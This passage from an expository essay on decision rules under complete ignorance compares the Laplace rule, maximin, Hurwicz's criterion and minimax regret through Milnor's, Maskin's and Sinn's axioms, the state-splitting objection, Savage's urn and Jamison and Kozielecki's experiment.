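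Maskin's version of the theorem assumes symmetry, weak dominance, column duplication, and a ranking of acts that does not change when new acts are added. Someone who uses the Laplace rule would accept all of these except column duplication. It follows from the four assumptions that two acts with the same best and worst outcomes must tie, whatever their other outcomes are.

The proof for three states takes a few lines. Let the worst outcome be 0 and the best 10.

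1. With two states, (0, 10) and (10, 0) tie by symmetry.
2. Split the second state into two copies. By column duplication, (0, 10, 10) and (10, 0, 0) tie.
3. By symmetry, (10, 0, 0) ties with (0, 0, 10). So (0, 10, 10) ties with (0, 0, 10).
4. Any act (0, x, 10), with x between 0 and 10, is at least as good as (0, 0, 10) and no better than (0, 10, 10), by weak dominance. Since those two tie, (0, x, 10) ties with both.

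The third step is hard to accept because it makes an act that yields 10 in two states out of three no better than one that yields 10 in just one of them, even though the first is at least as good in every state. By the same argument, with a hundred states, an act that yields 10 in 99 of them ties with an act that yields 10 in one. The Hurwicz formula's indifference between (0, 4, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 4, 4) follows from the axioms, so any rule that satisfies them has the same defect.

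Minimax regret satisfies symmetry and column duplication but avoids the defect. When only two acts are available, it ties (0, 10, 10) with (10, 0, 0), and (10, 0, 0) with (0, 0, 10). But between (0, 10, 10) and (0, 0, 10), the largest regrets are 0 and 10, so it chooses (0, 10, 10). The first two ties don't imply a third because they come from separate tables and minimax regret doesn't satisfy row adjunction.

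The result holds even without a list of states. Ben Larbi, Konieczny and Marquis (2010), in *A Characterization of Optimality Criteria for Decision Making under Complete Ignorance*, describe an act only by the set of its possible outcomes. Under their main axiom, when two acts share an outcome, the first act is at least as good as the second if none of its other outcomes is worse than any of the second's other outcomes.

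The acts {0, 5, 10} and {0, 10} share the outcomes 0 and 10. Setting aside the 10 leaves {0, 5} and {0}, so the first act is at least as good as the second. Setting aside the 0 instead leaves {5, 10} and {10}, so the second is at least as good as the first. The acts therefore tie, and the 5 makes no difference. A set of outcomes doesn't record how many states lead to each one, so a rule in this framework cannot count states.

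### From the extremes to maximin, Hurwicz and regret

Hurwicz characterised the class of rules that depend only on an act's best and worst outcomes, and Milnor singled out the rule within it that bears Hurwicz's name. Let α be the certain utility that is as good as an act with a best outcome of 1 and a worst outcome of 0. Strong domination keeps α between 0 and 1. Linearity then fixes the value of every other act, because stretching and shifting the scale turns 1 and 0 into any other best and worst outcomes, M and m, and turns α into αM + (1 − α)m. Continuity covers the borderline cases.

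Adding convexity instead of linearity leads to maximin. The acts (0, 0, 8) and (0, 8, 0) tie, and by convexity their midpoint, (0, 4, 4), is at least as good as either. So lowering the best outcome from 8 to 4 does not make the act worse. Repeating this step lowers it to 2, then to 1, and so on. By continuity, an act with a worst outcome of 0 is worth no more than a certain 0, so only the worst outcome matters.

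Milnor also derived minimax regret from this argument. Column linearity allows us to subtract the highest utility in each column from every entry in that column without changing the ranking. Each entry is then minus a regret, and an act's worst entry is minus its largest regret, so maximin on the new table gives the same ranking as minimax regret on the old one. The argument for maximin then works with acts whose entries never exceed the highest entry in their column, so special row adjunction is enough.

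These proofs assume that any utility can occur in any state. Puppe and Schlag give the example of a firm whose results in a recession are always worse than its results in a boom. No act could have the two results swapped, so symmetry doesn't restrict how the firm compares the two states. A rule that ignored the recession and applied maximin to the boom alone would then satisfy all of Milnor's axioms for maximin. Puppe and Schlag restore the theorem for cases where the possible utilities overlap across states by using a mild axiom related to Rubin's postulate, in which the trivial problem always gives the same utility. Milnor's proof of the Laplace rule relies on the same assumption, because sorting and subtracting also move utilities between states.

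### Two conditions on columns

Hurwicz credited his axioms to Chernoff's draft, so the theorem for the Laplace rule, which weights every state equally, and the theorem for the rules that use only each act's best and worst outcomes have a common source. Ordering, symmetry, row adjunction and strong domination lead to the Laplace rule when combined with column linearity, and to the rules that use only the best and worst outcomes when combined with column duplication and continuity. No rule can satisfy all of these axioms. Of Milnor's four rules, only minimax regret satisfies both column linearity and column duplication, but it violates row adjunction.

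*A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* explores what is possible without column duplication. Its rule sorts an act's outcomes from worst to best and applies a fixed weight to each position. Equal weights give the Laplace rule, and putting all the weight on the worst outcome gives maximin. Many rules lie in between, including cautious ones that give some weight to every outcome.

One axiom offered for this family is that if a ties with b and c ties with d, then a + c ties with b + d. This is too strong. By symmetry, (1, 0) ties with (0, 1), so adding (1, 0) to both makes (2, 0) tie with (1, 1), which only equal weights allow. The axiom has to apply only when the acts being added rank the states in the same order. Column linearity also permits adding the same act to both sides of a comparison, so together with symmetry it rules out caution.

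A person who assigns probabilities to the states can satisfy both column conditions. If rain has a probability of 0.4, splitting it into rain with thunder and rain without divides the 0.4 between two states and leaves every act's expected utility unchanged. Symmetry rules this out because it requires all states to have equal weights both before and after the split. The two conditions therefore conflict only for someone who treats all states alike, however finely they are described. Maskin thinks column duplication captures complete ignorance better than any other axiom.

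## Objections, replies and later results, 1957 to 2026

The main objection to the Laplace rule is that its advice depends on how finely a person describes the world. Gustafsson gives an example with two acts, a = (8, 2) and b = (1, 7). Their averages are 5 and 4, so the rule picks a. Suppose the second state is rain, and the person divides it according to when the rain starts, although the time makes no difference to either act:

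| Act | No rain | Rain starts before noon | Rain starts after noon | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| b | 1 | 7 | 7 | 5 |

The rule now picks b. The person has learned nothing about the weather and has the same two acts to choose from, so the reversal comes entirely from the change in description.

The game theorist Ken Binmore regards this as fatal. He asks why a completely ignorant person should accept that two copies of a state are different states with equal probabilities. He therefore counts column duplication among the indispensable axioms for decisions under ignorance, along with ordering, symmetry, row adjunction and strong domination. These axioms are consistent, since maximin satisfies them all.

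### What column duplication costs

Replacing strong domination with admissibility makes the axioms inconsistent. The proof for rules that use only the best and worst outcomes showed that column duplication, symmetry, ordering and row adjunction together make (0, 0, 10) tie with (0, 10, 10). But (0, 10, 10) is better in the second state and equal in the others, so admissibility requires it to rank higher.

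Gustafsson and the philosopher Richard Pettigrew found this clash by slightly different routes and drew different conclusions from it. In *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty*, Pettigrew wanted a rule for selecting a person's degrees of belief before they have any evidence. He liked Hurwicz's approach, but concluded that looking only at the best and worst outcomes is too restrictive and that Hurwicz's axioms "sail very close to inconsistency". Gustafsson concluded that if the other axioms are plausible, every plausible rule depends on how one divides the states, so this dependence is not a reason to reject the Laplace rule in particular.

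Even leximin, a very cautious rule, can change its ranking when a state is split in two. Leximin works like maximin but breaks ties by comparing the second-worst outcomes, then the third-worst, and so on, so it satisfies admissibility. It ranks (0, 5) and (5, 0) equally. When the second state is split, these become (0, 5, 5) and (5, 0, 0), and leximin prefers the first because its second-worst outcome is 5 rather than 0.

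Gustafsson's argument depends on the axioms it keeps, and one can give up either of two others. Duplicating states doesn't affect Savage's combination of minimax regret and admissibility, because splitting a state creates no new regrets and no new cases of dominance. But the combination violates row adjunction and the contraction condition, which choice theorists call the Chernoff condition or Sen's property alpha.

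The other possibility is to deny that the person can rank every pair of acts. Someone who calls every undominated act optimal can accept both column duplication and admissibility, because they say only that neither (0, 1) nor (1, 0) is better, not that the two are equally good. Gustafsson replies that each advantage of one act is matched by an equal advantage of the other, so there is no reason to call them incomparable. This is persuasive if the two states are on a par. But someone who suspects that one state covers many more possibilities than the other, without knowing which, might reasonably refuse to call the acts equal.

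### Looking for the right list of states

Defenders of equal weighting have also tried to answer the objection directly. *Bayesian Decisions under Total and Partial Ignorance* (Jamison and Kozielecki, 1967) contains a defence by Dean Jamison and an experiment he ran with Kozielecki.

Jamison describes total ignorance with a second layer of probabilities, in which every possible assignment of probabilities to the states is equally plausible. With two states, the probability of the first could be any number from 0 to 1, and the average of these numbers is ½. With m states, the expected probabilities are equal because the assumption treats the states alike, and they add up to 1, so each is 1/m. Maximising expected utility then gives the Laplace rule.

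According to Jamison, a person who merges two states is no longer totally ignorant about the new list, because the probability of the merged state is the sum of the two original probabilities. Someone who starts with the three weather states and merges the two rainy ones should give rain a probability of ⅔, not ½, and should still choose b.

This keeps a person consistent from one table to the next. Someone who starts with "rain" and "no rain" and then splits rain in two should give "no rain" a probability of ½ and each kind of rain ¼, and should still choose a. But Jamison leaves the choice of starting table to the person, so the original disagreement remains.

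The second layer of probabilities does help once evidence comes in. Jamison considers a shopper who has bought grapes 15 times at the same store and has never had rotten ones. If a state has occurred n times in r trials, and the person began in total ignorance about m states, its probability on the next trial is:

(n + 1) / (r + m)

The probability of rotten grapes next time is 1/18 with three states (green, ripe and rotten) and 1/17 with two (rotten and not rotten). Before the first purchase, the two lists gave ⅓ and ½. The choice of list therefore matters very little after 15 purchases, which is reassuring for a statistician, but it matters a great deal to someone who has to decide without any data.

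Another idea is to merge states if each available act has the same utility in all of them. Jamison suggests this as a way to handle infinitely many states. With two acts and utilities rounded to three levels, for example, there are only 3² = 9 possible columns. Merging also leaves no duplicate columns to argue about.

The list of states then depends on which acts are available. In the weather example, the two rainy states have identical columns, so the person merges them and picks a. If an act worth (0, 0, 1) becomes available, the rainy columns differ, so the person has to count three states and picks b. The new act changes the choice even though nobody wants it, which is what Chernoff objected to in minimax regret.

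Gustafsson considers a version that avoids this by treating two states as different if some possible act, available or not, would have different outcomes in them. But one can probably think of such an act for almost any split. For example, a bet on whether the rain starts before noon would separate the two rainy states. The number of states would grow enormously, and Gustafsson leaves the problem open.

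Spreading the probabilities over an act's outcomes instead of over the states does not help either. The acts (2, 1, 1) and (2, 2, 1) have the same possible outcomes, 1 and 2, so they would tie, even though (2, 2, 1) dominates.

### Savage's urn

Savage used a puzzle about an urn to attack the principle of insufficient reason. The urn contains two white balls, two black balls, or one of each. If these three states are equally likely, the chance of one white and one black ball is ⅓. If both balls are drawn in turn and the four possible orders of colours are equally likely, the chance is ½.

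Jamison and Sinn both claim to resolve the puzzle but get different answers. Jamison treats the two draws as independent trials with the same unknown chance p of black, where every value of p is equally plausible. The chance of black and then white is the average of p(1 − p), which is 1/6. White and then black has the same chance, so the chance of drawing one black and one white is 1/3. Jamison admits that other assumptions could give 1/2 or almost any other number.

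Sinn (1980), in *A Rehabilitation of the Principle of Insufficient Reason*, treats which of the two lists to use as another thing the person doesn't know. Each list gets a probability of ½, so the chance of one white and one black ball is the average of ⅓ and ½, or 5/12. In Gustafsson's example, the same method gives the dry state a probability of 5/12, the average of ½ and ⅓. Both acts then have an expected utility of 4½, so the person may choose either.

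Sinn's method is a neat compromise, but it raises the same problem again, because it requires a complete list of the possible lists of cases. Someone might also divide the cases into "same colour" and "different colours", which gives ½ again and changes the average from 5/12 to 4/9.

Sinn accepts that the answer depends on how the person sees the problem, and explains why using a famous mistake by the French mathematician Jean le Rond d'Alembert. D'Alembert wanted the chance of getting heads at least once in two tosses of a coin. Since the second toss is unnecessary if the first lands heads, he counted three equally likely cases: heads, tails then heads, and tails twice. This gave him ⅔, but the right answer is ¾.

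Sinn says that if d'Alembert saw no reason to think one case likelier than another, ⅓ for each was the right subjective probability for him. Drawing the tosses as a tree would have shown him that the first case has a probability of ½ and the others ¼ each. On this view, equal weighting is advice about what to do with one's present understanding, and it does not guarantee that two reasonable people will agree.

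### An experiment on equal weighting

Jamison and Kozielecki tested whether people treat unknown states alike. They asked 30 Stanford psychology students to imagine a device that had counted 1,000 particles of several types, but did not tell them how common each type was. Ten students considered two types, ten considered four and ten considered eight, all named with Greek letters. The students estimated, for instance, the probability that fewer than 500 of the particles were of a particular type.

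The answers did not differ significantly between types, and in interviews afterwards the students confirmed that they had no reason to favour any type. This is consistent with symmetry, but the groups had only ten members each, and the meaningless labels gave the students little reason to answer differently.

The estimates matched Jamison's theory only when there were two types. With four types, the theory gives a probability of 0.875 that fewer than 500 particles are of a given type. The curve that best fits the students' answers gives about 0.68. From these curves one can work out the average share that the students implicitly expected each type to have:

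| Number of types | Expected share of each type in theory | Share implied by the answers | Sum of the implied shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 1.01 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 1.52 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 1.98 |

The shares should add up to 1, so the students with four or eight types had inconsistent beliefs, and a bookmaker could have exploited them. The students treated the types alike without giving each one a probability of 1/m. The experiment asked only for estimates, so it provides no direct evidence about how people choose between acts.

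### Other arguments for equal weights

Sinn's main contribution is a derivation that uses only a ranking of acts and the independence axiom from the theory of risk, without column linearity or utilities. Under the independence axiom, replacing part of a gamble with something equally good leaves the gamble equally good.

Suppose an urn contains black and white balls in unknown proportions, and a person can win $100 by betting on the colour of one drawn ball. A person with no idea about the proportions should regard the two bets as equally good. By independence, a coin toss that decides which bet to place is then as good as either bet. But the toss has a winning chance of exactly ½, whatever the urn contains. If a share p of the balls is black, the chance is:

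½p + ½(1 − p) = ½

So a bet on the unknown urn is as good as a bet with a known chance of ½. For n states, shifting the act's results along by one state at a time gives n equally good acts. Choosing among them with a fair n-sided die gives each result a known probability of 1/n, so the original act is as good as a gamble with those probabilities.

Howard Raiffa had already used the coin toss to argue that people are making a mistake when they prefer, as Ellsberg found, to bet on an urn with a known, equal mix, and Sinn agrees. People typically say they would pay no more for a bet on a colour chosen by coin toss than for a bet on a colour of their choice, although the toss gives them the same odds as the known urn.

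A cautious person could avoid the inconsistency by paying more for the toss. Under maximin, each bet is worth 0 and the toss is worth ½. The toss protects against choosing the wrong colour, but under the independence axiom that protection has no value. Sinn's argument is therefore unlikely to persuade anyone who thinks unknown odds are a reason for caution.

Maskin replaces column linearity with the condition that adding a state in which all the acts have equally good outcomes should not change which acts are optimal. This may be easier to accept. For example, if an earthquake would ruin every plan equally, the possibility of an earthquake should not affect the choice of plan. Maximin violates this condition because it ranks (1, 1) above (3, 0), but ranks (1, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 0) equally when an earthquake state is added in which both acts yield 0.

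In Maskin's theorem, this condition leads to the Laplace rule when combined with ordering, row adjunction, symmetry, admissibility and continuity. The proof has four steps:

1. Since states in which acts agree don't matter, a theorem by the economist Gérard Debreu allows us to score each act by adding up a separate value for each state.
2. By symmetry, the same function g converts utilities into values in every state.
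3. By admissibility, g always increases with utility.
4. By linearity, g must be a straight line, so the scores rank acts by their total utility.

Maskin's statement of the theorem omits linearity, which the theorem needs. The cautious rule that scores an act as minus the sum of 2^(−u) satisfies every condition Maskin lists. It ranks (1, 1) above (3, 0), but when all utilities are divided by ten, it ranks (0.3, 0) above (0.1, 0.1). Linearity rules out such reversals, which should not occur because the unit of utility is arbitrary.

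Maskin also questions whether this kind of utility belongs in the theory. It comes from axioms about gambles with known probabilities, and he finds that a little odd in a theory that rejects probabilities. He therefore asks what happens if only the ranking of outcomes matters.

If there are infinitely many levels of outcomes, only leximin and its opposite, leximax, satisfy ordering, row adjunction, symmetry, admissibility and the condition about states in which all acts agree. Leximax compares the best outcomes first. Requiring that the person not always choose as if the best will happen leaves only leximin.

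Maskin proves this by treating each state as a member of a society and applying a theorem about fair social choices. The result shows how much equal weighting depends on comparing the sizes of gains and losses. Preferring (9, 0) to (1, 1) requires judging that a gain of 8 in one state outweighs a loss of 1 in the other. Without such comparisons, similar axioms lead to extreme caution.

### Later work on regret

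Minimax regret has also found more support than Chernoff's counterexample might suggest. Stoye (2011) characterised the main rules within a single framework, in which the states have no probabilities but each state determines known probabilities for the results. He found that von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom is what selects minimax regret over maximin.

This fits the earlier example of Rubin's postulate, where mixing both acts with the same trivial problem reversed the choice made by maximin. The mixture can move an act's worst outcome to another state, but it shrinks every regret by the same proportion, so it cannot reverse a choice made by minimax regret.

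Independence supports minimax regret here but equal weights in Sinn's proof because Sinn ranks each act without regard to what else is available. Under minimax regret, (1, 0) ties with the coin toss (½, ½) when only those two are available, and the toss likewise ties with (0, 1). When all three are available, their largest regrets are 1, ½ and 1, so the toss ranks first. Sinn finds this dependence on the other options unconvincing but gives no argument. For anyone who accepts independence, the choice between equal weights and minimax regret depends largely on row adjunction.

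Regret rules can also satisfy admissibility without a separate principle. According to Jamison and Kozielecki's report, F. Atkinson, J. Church and B. Harris proposed axioms for complete ignorance in 1964, in the style of Chernoff and Milnor, and proved that a class of rules satisfies them. In 1965 the statistician Bradley Efron extended these rules to more problems and named them "iterated minimax regret rules".

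The name suggests applying minimax regret again to the acts that tie for the smallest maximum regret. Suppose (1, 3, 0, 0) and (1, 3, 0, ½) tie because of regrets elsewhere in the table. Between these two alone, the maximum regrets are ½ and 0, so the second round picks (1, 3, 0, ½), which dominates the other. Jamison still preferred equal weights because he wanted a rule that maximises expected utility and can incorporate evidence.

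### Chernoff's own reading

In 2014, Chernoff wrote that he had taken his theorem to mean that there could be no objective way of doing science. He never presented it as a success for equal weighting. He did not explain how the theorem led him to that conclusion about science, but the problem of splitting states suggests one reason. If the only acceptable rule depends on how scientists list the possibilities, two scientists with the same data and aims could reach different decisions.

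Chernoff remained a frequentist, judging statistical methods by how they perform over repeated use and not by probabilities for hypotheses. He objected to the Bayesian approach mainly because it needs prior probabilities. If these express a person's initial beliefs, he asked, is the person born with them? Supposedly neutral priors may introduce hidden assumptions in complicated problems. It also bothered him that Bayesian methods do not need randomization, although random sampling is so important in statistics.

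Chernoff acknowledged that frequentist criteria conflict with reasonable conditions for rational choice. In his conversation with Bather, he said that the Bayesian position had won on philosophical foundations, because any coherent procedure has to be Bayesian, but that people are not capable of carrying out such a procedure. By 2014 he had come to think that nobody understands a statistical problem until they can state it as a Bayesian decision problem, though they need not solve it by Bayesian methods. Chernoff died on 6 July 2026, aged 103, according to the Harvard Department of Statistics.
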